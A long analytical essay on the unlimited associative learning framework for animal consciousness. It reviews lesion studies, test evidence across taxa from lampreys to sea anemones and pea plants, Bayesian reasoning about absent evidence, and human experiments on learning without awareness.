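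Two abilities can also depend on the same mechanism without being correlated across individuals. Every car in a new fleet may run its lights and radio from one battery, but if all the batteries are sound, a car with a dim light is no more likely than the others to have a bad radio. Similarly, all bees might use one mechanism for trace and second-order conditioning, and the differences in performance between bees might have other causes. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a common factor describes a population, not the abilities of any one individual. To find out what an individual's abilities depend on, an experimenter has to interfere with the mechanism.

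### Brain damage

Birch and colleagues begin with the hippocampus because damage to it impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats. They predict that the same damage will also impair second-order conditioning and compound learning to some extent. A finding that injured animals lost trace conditioning but performed normally on the other criteria would count against this prediction.

The evidence on compound learning is mixed. Hippocampal damage also disrupts rats' ability to learn that a place is dangerous. This resembles compound learning because a place is a combination of features, though a rat could fear just one of them. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, rats with hippocampal damage feared the light alone but not the whole combination. They could apparently still learn a chain of associations from light to tone to shock, with a 40-second gap between the tone and the shock.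 The groups were small, but this suggests that hippocampal damage doesn't always prevent learning across a gap.

Birch and colleagues predict that any injury that affects one ability will affect the rest to some extent. Such a dissociation is a problem for that prediction, but not necessarily for the idea of overlapping mechanisms, which doesn't imply so much. A car's lights and radio share a battery, but a broken headlight bulb leaves the radio working. If the five abilities share some parts and not others, some injuries should impair all of them and others only one.

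The expected effect of brain damage on second-order conditioning depends on the procedure. *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* explains that when a tone comes before a light that already has a meaning, the tone seems to become linked to the response that the light produces. When the tone and light come at the same time, the tone becomes linked to the light itself. Damage to a region that stores links between stimuli could therefore abolish second-order conditioning in one experiment and spare it in another. The review identifies only one study of second-order conditioning in rats with damage to the retrosplenial cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus.

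A difference in difficulty between two tasks can also look like a dissociation. Trace conditioning takes more training than delay conditioning, so an injury that slightly weakened all learning might show up only in the trace test. *Differential Effects of Lateral and Medial Entorhinal Cortex Lesions* controlled for this by giving rats ten trials when 28 seconds separated the tone from the shock and three when there was no gap. The experimenters' earlier work suggested that this would produce similar levels of fear. A fair test of the cluster would need to match the second-order, compound and revaluation tasks for difficulty as well.

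Counting a general impairment as support would be equally misleading. In *Reversal Learning and Associative Memory Impairments in a BACHD Rat Model*, rats with a genetic change that models Huntington disease had trouble with reversal, and 15 of them also showed less fear than 13 ordinary rats after plain delay conditioning. A rat that struggles to learn that a tone means a shock will probably do badly on every UAL criterion, whether or not the criteria share anything beyond simple learning.

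The best support for the prediction comes from the honeybee's mushroom bodies. Finke and colleagues report that bees do not need them to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, but do need them for reversal and for patterning tasks in which each part is rewarded alone and the combination is not. This matches the stricter prediction, which requires two criteria to fail together while simple learning survives.

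There is a plausible reason why patterning should depend on the mushroom bodies. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* explains that a network with one layer of connections can only add up the values of the parts. Responding to the combination requires a further layer of cells, which the mushroom bodies contain. The paper's computer model of a pathway that bypasses them failed when the parts were rewarded and the mixture was not. It did succeed when only the mixture was rewarded, because that task can be solved by adding.

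Real bees seem to need their mushroom bodies for both kinds of patterning. *Bimodal Patterning Discrimination in Harnessed Honey Bees* cites an experiment in which drugs that inhibited the mushroom bodies disrupted both. So the tasks that require mushroom bodies may not be exactly those that require an animal to learn combinations of stimuli as wholes.

Damage to the mushroom bodies impairs both reversal and patterning, yet the two abilities correlated only weakly in individual bees. These findings are compatible because healthy bees all have working mushroom bodies, and the differences in their scores may come from other sources. The joint impairment does not prove that the abilities share a mechanism, since damage to a large structure can disrupt several separate mechanisms at once. Finke and colleagues suggest that reversal and patterning may rely on different neurons within the mushroom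 bodies.

An experimenter could investigate this by silencing smaller groups of cells and also testing the same bees on trace and second-order conditioning. A group of cells that was necessary for all of these tasks, but not for learning to associate a single odour with sugar, would be a good candidate for the shared mechanism that Birch and colleagues propose.

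## Missing evidence in little-studied animals

Silencing chosen groups of cells is possible only in animals whose brains researchers know well. For most animals, there is almost no evidence on the five criteria. If nobody has found UAL in a group, the reason may be that nobody has tested for it, that the test used a method that could not have worked, that experiments gave conflicting results, or that the animals failed a fair test. Only failure in a fair test is strong evidence that the ability is missing.

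### Jawless fishes

Hagfish and lampreys, the only living vertebrates without jaws, matter because the framework uses living animals to date the origin of consciousness. If nearly all living vertebrates have UAL, including these two groups, the common ancestor of vertebrates probably had it in the Cambrian period, around 500 million years ago. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues thought that all vertebrates seemed to have the necessary brain structures. But Suzuki's (2021) review of research on both groups, *Consciousness in Jawless Fishes*, listed UAL as "not determined" in each.

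Suzuki found no learning experiments on hagfish that bear on whether they are capable of unlimited associative learning, though such experiments look feasible. Hagfish feed in aquariums, and researchers have watched them in a T-shaped maze with food or something noxious in one arm. Their eyes have degenerated in the deep sea, but an experimenter could make compound stimuli from smells, tastes and touches.

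Lampreys are harder to test. The adults that laboratories can obtain are either young and have not yet migrated downstream, or mature and returning upstream, and neither group has any appetite. A lamprey that ignored a signal for food might be unable to learn, or it might not want the food. Experimenters have also tried punishments. They gave lampreys a weak light, a mild shock, a light touch, a sound or an odour, followed three to five seconds later by a strong light, a strong shock or a harmful touch. The lampreys showed only alpha conditioning, in which training revives or strengthens a reaction that the signal could already produce.

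Bronfman and colleagues excluded the sea slug *Aplysia* for much the same reason, so this kind of result should also count against a lamprey. The main difference between the two animals is in their brains. Suzuki describes a layered visual centre in the adult lamprey that contains a map of what the eyes see, combines it with information from the electrical sense, and exchanges signals with cells involved in reward. Bronfman and colleagues report no comparably complex hierarchy in *Aplysia*. That is a reason to treat the animals differently, but the case for UAL in lampreys then depends on anatomy, and the learning experiments count against it.

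### The animals the framework excludes

If a criterion is necessary for UAL, an animal that really fails it does not have UAL. Bronfman and colleagues exclude the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* on the criterion of learning about compound stimuli. They write that it has "never been shown" to learn a compound as a whole and that it "can only" associate each feature separately with the outcome. But the lack of a demonstration does not show that the worm is unable to learn compounds. To support that claim, an experimenter would have to show that the worms could detect each of several stimuli and learn about it alone, but still failed a task such as the four-stimulus test.

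The inference is nevertheless more reasonable for *C. elegans* than for most invertebrates. The worm is one of the most intensively studied animals in biology, so researchers have had many opportunities to come across compound learning. Bronfman and colleagues also cite a doctoral thesis in which the worms learned only when the signal and the outcome occurred together, but suggest that this may have been a form of sensitization, in which case the worms had not learned that the signal predicted the outcome.

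The case against UAL in *Aplysia* rests on both behaviour and anatomy, since the parts of its nervous system that integrate information seem unspecialized. The anatomical argument is limited because Bronfman and colleagues' list of relevant brain structures comes from animals that they had already credited with UAL. Those structures vary widely, from the cortex in mammals to the mushroom bodies in insects and the vertical lobe in octopuses. A researcher using that list might not recognize another arrangement that did the same job.

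If applied consistently, the anatomical argument would also support UAL in some of the excluded animals. Bronfman and colleagues report that nobody had found UAL in annelids, the phylum that includes earthworms, but that some annelids have interacting brain centres comparable to those of vertebrates. In the 2020 primer, Birch and colleagues report Ginsburg and Jablonka's conjecture that annelids lack UAL and their warning that researchers have not studied many annelid and mollusc species well enough. Most of the annelids covered by the conjecture have not been tested.

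In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues thought the land snail *Helix* and the slug *Limax* might have UAL, but the primer conjectures that no gastropod does. The 2016 case rested on second-order conditioning, on blocking, in which an animal learns little about a redundant signal, and on the land snail's memory for smells, which resembles that of mammals at several levels of processing. Like the pond snail *Lymnaea*, both animals have passed one of the more demanding tests, so the conjecture that they lack UAL needs evidence that they fail another.

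An unsuitable method can make positive results doubtful, not only negative ones. Experimenters have reported conditioning in echinoderms, the phylum that includes starfish and sea urchins, but according to Bronfman and colleagues, the experiments lacked the controls needed to distinguish learning from sensitization. The results therefore neither support nor undermine the claim that echinoderms can learn associations.

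Results in flatworms conflict even for simple conditioning. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes attempts to train two species using a protocol based on Allan Jacobson's older experiments, another based on a 2026 study by James and colleagues, and other stimulus pairings suited to flatworms' senses. Neither species improved as much as the worms in the original studies, and three separate lineages of one species gave the same result. This range of tests makes it less likely that the training failed because of a poor choice of stimulus or strain, although the search was not exhaustive. If flatworms struggle to learn that a light predicts a shock, they are unlikely to have UAL.

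### Sea anemones and jellyfish

Cnidarians, which include corals, jellyfish and sea anemones, have nerve cells but no central brain. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues reported that only one experiment had found conditioning in a cnidarian, and that it "was not replicated". They also cited a literature search, supplemented by enquiries to leading researchers, that had found no study demonstrating conditioning in the group. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution*, a 2021 review, reached much the same conclusion and mentioned failed attempts.

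Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, count two early positive studies that had not been replicated. This could mean that others had repeated the experiments and failed to get the same results, or that nobody had repeated them. Botton-Amiot and colleagues suggest that the literature may be so small because researchers did not publish negative results, or because most of them preferred to work on other animals.

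Even the simpler kinds of learning are hard to establish in cnidarians. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* describes an experiment from 1905 in which *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, stopped contracting after repeated mechanical stimulation. It might have learned to ignore the stimulation, or it might have been tired. About fifty years later, other experimenters got the same result and then used light as the stimulus instead. The animals contracted again, so they had not been too tired to respond.

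Botton-Amiot and colleagues trained the starlet sea anemone, which has no eyes but reacts to light. They paired a light with a shock of about one second, which makes the anemone pull in its tentacles and mouth region. Training consisted of 20 rounds over 50 minutes. Ten minutes later, they turned on the light alone for a minute and, without knowing which training each animal had received, counted how many retracted.

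| Treatment | Animals retracting when the light came on |
|---|---|
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at separate times | 30% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |
| Before training | 19% |

The important comparison is between 72% and 30%, because both groups received the same lights and shocks. The experimenters then repeated the comparison with software that measured each animal's length on video and counted only contractions of more than 10%. By that measure, 49% of 84 animals in the paired group retracted, compared with 24% of 82 in the unpaired group.

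The statistical evidence is a little weaker than the number of animals suggests. In the first experiment, the 36 animals in each group came from two dishes of 18. If something had disturbed one dish during the test, many of its animals might have retracted together, but the analysis treated them as independent. The second experiment is more convincing because it used about ten dishes per group. Both experiments came from the same laboratory, so independent replication is still needed.

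The evidence for box jellyfish appeared in the same year. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes how Jan Bielecki and his colleagues put 12 Caribbean box jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. These jellyfish live among mangrove roots and judge a root's distance by its contrast with the water, so a faint grey stripe looks like a distant root. At first, they swam into the wall. Over about seven minutes, their average distance from it rose from 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres, and their collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary on the study, notes that nobody had previously convincingly demonstrated operant conditioning in a cnidarian.

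Björn Brembs, who worked on the fruit-fly experiments with colours and patterns, told Science News that the number of jellyfish was small and their performance varied, but that experiments with more animals could convince him.

Bielecki's team also removed some of the jellyfish's rhopalia, the four knobs that each carry six eyes and about 1,000 nerve cells. They showed the isolated rhopalia faint bars and gave them weak electrical pulses in place of collisions. After training, the rhopalia responded to bars they had previously ignored, producing signals like those that accompany an escape in a whole jellyfish. This supports the claim that the animals learn, but it also makes their learning a poor sign of consciousness, because the rhopalia learned while cut off from the rest of the animal. The rats that learned to avoid shocks after their spinal cords were severed are a similar case.

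Neither experiment is evidence of UAL. The anemones learned about a single light that came on together with the shock, so there was no compound stimulus and no time gap to bridge. Bronfman and colleagues' objection about nematodes also applies to this simultaneous pairing. Neither team tested second-order conditioning or quick revaluation. Even the novelty criterion is in doubt, since 19% of the anemones retracted in the light before training, and the jellyfish already used contrast to steer around roots. Both animals may have adjusted a reaction they already had, as *Aplysia* does.

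### Pea plants

Linson and colleagues argued in a commentary on the primer that the framework was biased towards animals and that plants show many features of UAL. Birch and colleagues replied in 2021 that plants adjust to their surroundings in many ways but that the evidence for associative learning is "at best, scant". They knew of one positive study, a 2016 report by Gagliano and colleagues that pea plants could learn an association. Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 and did not replicate the result. Other critics had already argued that the original data were not significant evidence against a plausible alternative explanation.

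Birch and colleagues add that success would have shown only limited associative learning. They know of no evidence that plants can learn across a time gap, store integrated representations or revise values flexibly. The peas and the sea anemones both raise the question of how much a single surprising result, or the lack of one, should change anyone's mind.

### How much an empty record should matter

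Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the literature, that an animal has some ability. Let d be the probability that the existing research would have produced a positive result if the animal had it. Assume for now that an animal without the ability never produces a positive result. If the literature contains no positive result, the probability becomes:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

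Suppose p is 0.30. For a little-studied animal, there might be a 20% chance that anyone has run a suitable experiment and a 30% chance that such an experiment would succeed, so d is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. The probability after finding no positive result is then 0.282/0.982, or about 0.29, which is almost unchanged. If d is 0.90 instead, the probability falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04.

Three experiments that would each detect the ability 54% of the time would together bring d to about 0.90 (1 − 0.46³), provided their chances of failing are independent. Ten attempts to train adult lampreys with food would provide little more evidence than one, because the same lack of appetite would spoil them all.

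The possibility of unpublished failures makes an empty record stronger evidence that an animal lacks the ability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers have already run experiments with a 90% chance of detecting the ability if the animal has it, and that they publish only positive results. The overall chance of detection, d, is then 0.48, the average of 0.90 with those experiments and 0.06 without them. The probability that the animal has the ability falls to about 0.18, although the published record is still empty.

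False positives matter too, as in the case of the pea plants. Suppose an experiment detects learning 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 5% of the time when it is absent. If the probability that sea anemones can learn an association was 0.30 beforehand, one positive result raises it to 0.87. If the probability for pea plants was 0.01, the same result raises it only to 0.14, and a failed replication of equal quality lowers it to 0.03. A higher starting probability is reasonable for anemones because they have nerve cells, like many other animals in which researchers have found associative learning.

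### Grading the excluded animals

A list of animals with and without UAL cannot show how strong the evidence is. A 2021 report on sentience in cephalopods and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters and their relatives), which Birch led at the London School of Economics for the British government, used a better format. It gave a confidence level for each of eight criteria in each group of animals. Most of those criteria concerned pain and injury, so those confidence levels do not apply to UAL, but the same method would make a survey of UAL easier to interpret. The survey would also need to distinguish low confidence due to a lack of experiments from low confidence due to failed ones.

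| Organism | State of the evidence | Verdict on UAL |
|---|---|---|
| Hagfish | No relevant learning tests in Suzuki's review | Unknown |
| Lampreys | Food rewards unsuitable; only alpha conditioning with punishments | Uncertain; anatomy favours it more than behaviour does |
| *Aplysia* | Learns only about stimuli that already set off reflexes, according to Bronfman and colleagues | Probably absent |
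| *C. elegans* | Well studied, with no compound learning known to Bronfman and colleagues | Probably absent |
| *Helix*, *Limax* and *Lymnaea* | Second-order conditioning; tests with compound patterns unknown to Birch and colleagues | Possible |
| Annelids | Few species studied; promising brain structures in some | Unknown for most species |
| Planarian flatworms | Conflicting results on simple conditioning | Unlikely |
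| Sea anemones and box jellyfish | Simple associative learning reported; harder tests not part of the 2023 experiments | Unlikely but open |
| Pea plants | One positive study of simple conditioning, which failed to replicate | No evidence for it |

### Negative markers and the number of origins

All these verdicts concern learning, and UAL is only a positive marker of consciousness, so even a firm conclusion that *Aplysia* lacks UAL would not show that *Aplysia* is unconscious. Mallatt, another commentator on the primer, considered this a serious limitation. He wanted to add a negative marker to the framework, under which an animal without integrated internal maps of its surroundings and its own body would not be a serious candidate for consciousness.

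In their reply, Birch and colleagues say they see the idea's appeal but do not adopt it. They do not want to infer that an animal lacks experience because it lacks some component of UAL, "no matter how central it is". They also think the framework has a better chance of building a consensus the more questions it leaves open. And they suspect that consciousness may have appeared gradually, in which case there would be grey areas where no marker could draw a sharp line.

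Mallatt's proposal would make the framework more informative, but it would face the same lack of evidence. Lamprey larvae spend several years buried in riverbeds with immature eyes, and they develop image-forming vision only when they become adults. Suzuki suggests that a lamprey may change from an unconscious larva into a conscious adult. But a larva without a visual map might still have a map of touch on its body, and Suzuki lists maps of this general kind as "not determined" in larvae. Researchers would have to look for these maps and fail to find them before they could use Mallatt's marker to exclude the larva.

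The framework's supporters haven't always been as neutral as the 2021 reply suggests. Bronfman and colleagues wrote in 2016 that newborn babies can be sentient without being capable of UAL, because they have inherited the mechanisms that evolved to support it. But they also claimed that a lineage without UAL could not sustain sentience over evolutionary time. If that is correct, animals whose ancestors lacked UAL for hundreds of millions of years are probably not conscious. The absence of UAL would then be evidence against consciousness in a lineage, though not in an individual.

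The primer also relies on the absence of UAL when it counts origins. Birch and colleagues take the three conjectured origins of UAL as a hint that conscious experience also arose three times, unless UAL is much more widespread than they think. Three separate origins would require the lineages' common ancestors to have lacked consciousness, but a positive marker can only show that consciousness had appeared in a lineage by a certain date.

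Even the number of times UAL evolved is uncertain. The main alternative to three origins is a single early origin followed by losses in many lineages. Echinoderms are more closely related to vertebrates than to arthropods, nematodes are related to arthropods, and annelids and flatworms are related to molluscs. If echinoderms, nematodes, annelids, flatworms and gastropods all lack UAL, a single origin requires at least four or five separate losses, so three origins look simpler. But several of these absences are conjectures about animals that experimenters have hardly tested. If snails and some annelids turned out to have UAL, octopuses might have inherited it from an ancestor they share with both.

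Even if UAL arose three times, consciousness might have arisen only once, in an early animal that lacked UAL, and persisted in all its descendants. The primer's qualification about UAL being more widespread does not cover this possibility. The 2016 claim that sentience cannot last without UAL would rule it out, but that claim rests on an analogy with early cells, which Bronfman and colleagues thought would have died out without unlimited heredity. If binding or attention also helps an animal respond to events as they happen, as Godfrey-Smith argued, natural selection could have preserved consciousness for reasons unrelated to UAL.

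Comparing the mechanisms of learning could help establish how many times UAL evolved where behaviour alone cannot. Nagayasu Nakanishi, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the jellyfish study, told Science News that if different animals use similar cellular and chemical machinery for simple learning, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor, whereas very different machinery would suggest that such learning evolved more than once. For UAL, the comparison would have to include land snails and annelids, because their learning abilities bear on whether octopuses acquired it separately.

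## Which criteria are necessary, and for what

Calling a criterion such as trace conditioning "necessary" could mean three things: that an animal needs it to have UAL, that an animal needs it to be conscious, or that an animal needs to be conscious to do it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, trace conditioning might require consciousness even if many conscious animals cannot do it.

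Whether a criterion is necessary for UAL is a matter of definition. On the 2020 list, an animal that meets every criterion except trace conditioning does not have UAL. But Birch and colleagues do not apply their list consistently. When they summarize the framework later in the primer, they define UAL by novel and compound stimuli, second-order conditioning and trace conditioning, and leave out revaluation. When they predict what animals with UAL can do, they include reversal learning and add spatial learning, pattern completion and trade-offs between competing motives.

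### Necessary for consciousness

The framework's claims about what consciousness requires have changed more. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues described their seven characteristics of consciousness, the forerunners of the eight hallmarks, as "individually necessary and jointly sufficient" for minimal consciousness. They also called the characteristics necessary and sufficient, in the same words, for the system that makes UAL possible. If both claims are true, every conscious animal has the system for UAL, and an animal with only six of the seven characteristics is unconscious. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously called the characteristics only jointly sufficient.

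In 2020, Birch and colleagues claimed only that the hallmarks are jointly sufficient for consciousness, and denied that anyone was calling them necessary. Zacks and Jablonka repeated the weaker claim in 2023. The change makes the long list an advantage because, as Birch and colleagues point out, a more demanding list is more plausibly sufficient. A longer list also makes it riskier to claim that every hallmark is necessary. Someone who was 95% sure that each of the eight hallmarks was necessary, and whose doubts about them were independent, would be only about 66% sure that all eight were (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

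Neither version makes the learning criteria themselves necessary for an individual to be conscious. People whose trace conditioning is impaired by damage to the hippocampus can still describe what they see and feel.

The weaker claim also gives no grounds for excluding animals. Yet in *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg say that organisms without anything like the UAL architecture, including plants, fungi, single-celled organisms and cnidarians, are unlikely to be sentient. This is a claim about probability, so it does not contradict the 2020 position, but joint sufficiency cannot support it. The absence of a marker is evidence against consciousness only if conscious organisms usually have the marker, and nobody knows how many conscious organisms lack UAL.

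### Learning from unseen stimuli

To find out whether this kind of learning requires consciousness, researchers hide a stimulus from people, ask whether they noticed it, and check whether they learned about it anyway.

The wallaby pictures that Birch cited come from *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* (2014), in which Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues showed 30 people pictures of snakes and wallabies for six seconds at a time. Fifteen people got a shock at the end of every snake picture, and the other 15 got one at the end of every wallaby picture. In half the trials, the picture and a coloured pattern swapped between the two eyes every quarter of a second, which usually left people aware only of the pattern. Lipp and colleagues measured fear by changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises as people sweat.

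People reacted more strongly to the animal that came with shocks, and hiding the pictures made no significant difference. Afterwards, 12 of the 30 said they had seen something other than the pattern at least once. The other 18 also reacted more strongly to the shocked animal while the pictures were hidden (p = 0.029), but they could still see the pictures to some extent. When a final test asked everyone whether each of 40 hidden pictures was a snake, the 18 had an average sensitivity score that was low but significantly above zero, equivalent to about 56% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer.

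A bigger problem is that everyone saw the pictures clearly in the first eight trials, so they could learn which animal meant a shock before any picture was hidden. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* that this conscious learning could have carried over. The hidden pictures may only have revived a fear learned consciously. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of unconscious learning than Birch took it to be. It is also weak evidence of compound learning, since Lipp and colleagues acknowledge that any difference between the two sets of pictures, however subtle, might have been enough to produce the result.

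Lipp and colleagues were following up an experiment by Raio and colleagues (2012), who hid a male and a female fearful face and paired one of them with shocks. People reacted more to the paired face whether or not they had been aware of it. The paper's title, *Nonconscious fear is quickly acquired but swiftly forgotten*, also describes what Chen and colleagues found with simpler stimuli.

Chen and colleagues showed people patches of stripes tilted left or right and paired one tilt with shocks. The stripes switched colours so fast that the patches looked plain, and participants guessed the tilt only at chance level. Among 28 people shown coarse stripes, the skin response was stronger to the tilt paired with shocks (p = 0.024), although they did not expect a shock more after that tilt than after the other. The difference appeared within four trials and vanished once the shocks stopped. Another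 28 people shown fine stripes had no significant difference in response. Separate groups of 20 and 19 people who could see the stripes learned about both kinds, but more slowly, and kept reacting after the shocks stopped.

This is better evidence of unconscious learning, but it is not conclusive. Chen and colleagues also measured pupil size in 17 people with hidden coarse stripes, and found a difference in the first eight trials but none across all the trials. The contrast between coarse and fine stripes is uncertain too, because the two effects (0.57 and 0.21 standard deviations) could differ by chance in groups of this size. Even if the learning was unconscious, people had to learn only about a tilt, with no empty gap before the shock, and Birch and colleagues expect such simple learning to survive without awareness. A completely cortically blind patient, cited by Chen and colleagues, also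 showed this simple kind of learning, linking an unseen simple cue with a shock.

In Scott and colleagues' 2018 experiment, people linked a spoken name with a picture of a profession without being aware of either. This result is more of a challenge because the link crossed two senses, and the primer's main argument that UAL requires global broadcast is that UAL requires combining senses. If the result is sound, either broadcast can happen unconsciously or people can combine senses without it. But Birch is right that the experiment did not involve second-order conditioning, so the learning it showed falls well short of UAL.

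### Learning that seems to need awareness

In their 2021 reply, Birch and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that even parts of UAL require conscious experience of the stimuli. For trace conditioning, they cite a review by Clark, Manns and Squire (2002). In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, Gottlieb (2024) describes experiments by the same researchers that concern awareness of the order of the stimuli, rather than experience of the stimuli themselves. People heard a tone and, after a gap, felt a puff of air in the eye. Only those who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink in time. In a later experiment, some people had to predict the puff after each tone, while others had to predict their own blink. Only the first group learned across the gap.

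These experiments compared people who noticed that the tone predicted the puff with people who did not, and the tone itself was never hidden. Someone can consciously hear a tone without realizing that it predicts anything, so the results do not show that trace conditioning requires conscious experience of the stimuli. People may also have noticed the pattern because they had already begun to blink after the tone, in which case the learning came first.

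Other results suggest that trace conditioning does not need awareness. Gottlieb cites a 2012 study by Arzi and colleagues that found it in sleeping people, though a sleeper might conceivably experience a stimulus in a dream. Chen and colleagues cite a study of trace conditioning with masked, emotionally neutral pictures. Its evidence was indirect, because the effect of the masked training appeared as faster learning when people later saw the same stimuli clearly.

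The evidence on working memory is also divided. *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* describes an experiment in which 32 people had to remember the location of a hidden shape for 5 to 15 seconds. The paper's title is its conclusion, which suggests that awareness helps people retain information across a gap. But Gottlieb cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Gambarota and colleagues as evidence that information can enter working memory without awareness.

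For reversal learning, Birch and colleagues cite Travers and colleagues (2018), who concluded that people need awareness to learn quickly which visual cues are relevant. For operant (or instrumental) conditioning, they cite Skora and colleagues (2021), who concluded that it requires awareness. Two years earlier, Birch had cited two studies that found operant conditioning with unseen stimuli. Such disagreements are common. *The influence of signal strength on conscious and nonconscious neural processing* notes that even closely comparable studies of hidden emotional faces have produced contradictory results.

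More recent work has made simple learning look more dependent on awareness. Jablonka and Ginsburg cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Mertens and Engelhard, which suggests that fear conditioning may require awareness, and a 2023 paper by Skora and Scott, which extends the claim to all instrumental learning in people. If people cannot learn anything about unseen stimuli, hiding a stimulus will abolish all conditioning, including UAL, so the result will not show that UAL has a special connection to consciousness.

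Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest that human consciousness may be so dominant that people use it even for tasks that don't require it, or that simple instrumental learning may itself be a sign of consciousness. Rats with severed spinal cords can still learn, which is evidence against the second interpretation, at least for the simplest cases.

### How awareness tests mislead

All these experiments depend on separating aware people from unaware ones, and mistakes can bias the results in either direction. People who glimpse a faint shape may say they saw nothing because they are unsure. Gottlieb mentions a sceptical view that this explains even blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they deny seeing. On that view, they have poor conscious vision and are reluctant to report it. An experimenter who believes such denials will mistake conscious learning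 for unconscious learning.

Making people guess reduces this problem, but a short guessing test misses weak awareness. With 40 two-way guesses, a person needs 26 correct answers to do significantly better than chance at the 5% level. Someone who would get 60% right in the long run will fall short about two times in three. An experimenter who counts everyone below 26 as unaware will therefore include many people who saw something.

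The test may also cover the wrong feature. Lipp and colleagues asked people whether a hidden picture showed a snake. Someone who saw only a brown blur might fail that test but still have consciously learned that brown blurs come before shocks.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that learning requires awareness when the hidden stimulus was too weak. In a common method, the experimenter hides a picture shown to one eye by showing flickering patterns to the other. A low-contrast picture is easier to hide but may also be harder to learn about, even for people who can see it. A fair comparison would therefore use a visible picture with the same contrast. Distracting people from a stimulus has a similar drawback, because the distraction takes up attention and memory that they may need for learning.

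### The prediction about the whole package

The primer predicts that masking, distraction and blindsight will abolish UAL but may leave simpler learning intact. For the separate criteria, Birch and colleagues expect that an unseen stimulus will not support trace conditioning, second-order conditioning with compounds, learning about novel compounds or rapid revaluation, although it may still support delay conditioning. They also expect access to UAL to be accompanied by the same brain activity as conscious perception, whatever that activity turns out to be.

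The prediction about separate criteria is stronger than the argument requires. UAL could be a good marker even if people could meet each criterion unconsciously in a separate experiment, as long as they could not meet all of them together unconsciously. The prediction also conflicts with Birch's view a year earlier that learning about novel and compound stimuli might not require awareness, although the experiments he relied on are open to doubt.

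The stronger the evidence that one criterion requires consciousness, the less there is to gain from testing the others in an animal that meets it. If trace conditioning requires consciousness, then UAL must too, because UAL includes trace conditioning. But an animal that passed a sound test of trace conditioning would already have given sufficient evidence of consciousness, so nobody would need to test it on the other four criteria.

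Birch raised this possibility for second-order conditioning in 2019. He knew of no experiment that had demonstrated it with unseen stimuli, but also of none that had looked for it and failed to find it. If second-order conditioning by itself turned out to require consciousness, the evidence from snails would become much more important.

In 2021, Birch and colleagues wrote that they had seen no evidence that anyone could meet all the UAL criteria unconsciously. This is weak support for the prediction if nobody has tried, and Birch knew of no attempt in 2019. An experimenter could test the prediction by adapting the honeybee design for people, replacing odour mixtures with hidden combinations of colour and tilt. A second group would get the same combinations, equally faint but visible. If only the second group succeeded, that would support the prediction. If both groups failed, the task was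 probably too hard, and if both succeeded, UAL would not require awareness.

### A cluster of symptoms

Birch has also proposed a way to use such abilities without treating any of them as necessary or the whole set as sufficient. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), as Gottlieb describes it, Birch hypothesizes that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier than unconscious perception does, with trace conditioning and rapid reversal learning among the candidates. Researchers would look for the same cluster in animals and treat each ability like a symptom of a disease, which is weak evidence alone but stronger evidence when other symptoms accompany it.

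This approach suits the existing animal evidence better, since separate experiments on the same species count even if nobody has tested all the criteria together. However, showing that consciousness makes a task easier is weaker than showing that the task requires it. If people needed five trials to learn about a stimulus they saw and fifty to learn about one they didn't, a bee that took fifty trials would provide little evidence of consciousness. Comparing the same animal across conditions would be more informative. The primer includes a prediction of this kind, that conditions equivalent to masking in people will make animals fail the UAL tasks but leave their simpler learning intact.

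Birch calls the approach "theory-light" because he thinks the basic hypothesis is compatible with all the popular theories of consciousness. Gottlieb replies that researchers also have to agree which abilities belong in the cluster, and argues that trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness on only a few theories. Trace conditioning seems to require attention, because distraction disrupts it in people and apparently in insects. It also requires working memory, which Gottlieb equates with global access, one of the eight hallmarks. So whether trace conditioning counts as evidence of consciousness depends on whether global access does.

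Gottlieb requires evidence to have a probable explanatory connection with what it supports. For example, a man who takes his wife's birth control pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but his taking them is not evidence that he won't, because the pills are not the reason. The table shows whether, in his view, the main theories allow such a connection between global access and consciousness.

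| Theory | What makes a perception conscious | Connection with global access, according to Gottlieb |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Entry into a workspace that shares information across the brain | Yes |
| Attended intermediate-level representation | Attention that makes it available to working memory | Yes, but the theory is a close relative of the workspace theory |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | A mechanism that marks it as a reliable picture of the world | Plausibly yes |
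| Recurrent processing | Signals that return from higher to lower visual areas | No |
| Most higher-order theories | Awareness of being in that mental state | No |
| Integrated information, in its strong form | A maximum of integrated information | Doubtful |
| Midbrain theory | Its place in a midbrain model of the animal in space, or an equivalent | No |

He gives the example of fruit flies, which have learned about visual stimuli across gaps of up to 20 seconds. Even if this learning requires a global workspace, defenders of most higher-order theories would still deny that the flies are conscious, because there is no evidence that flies represent their own mental states.

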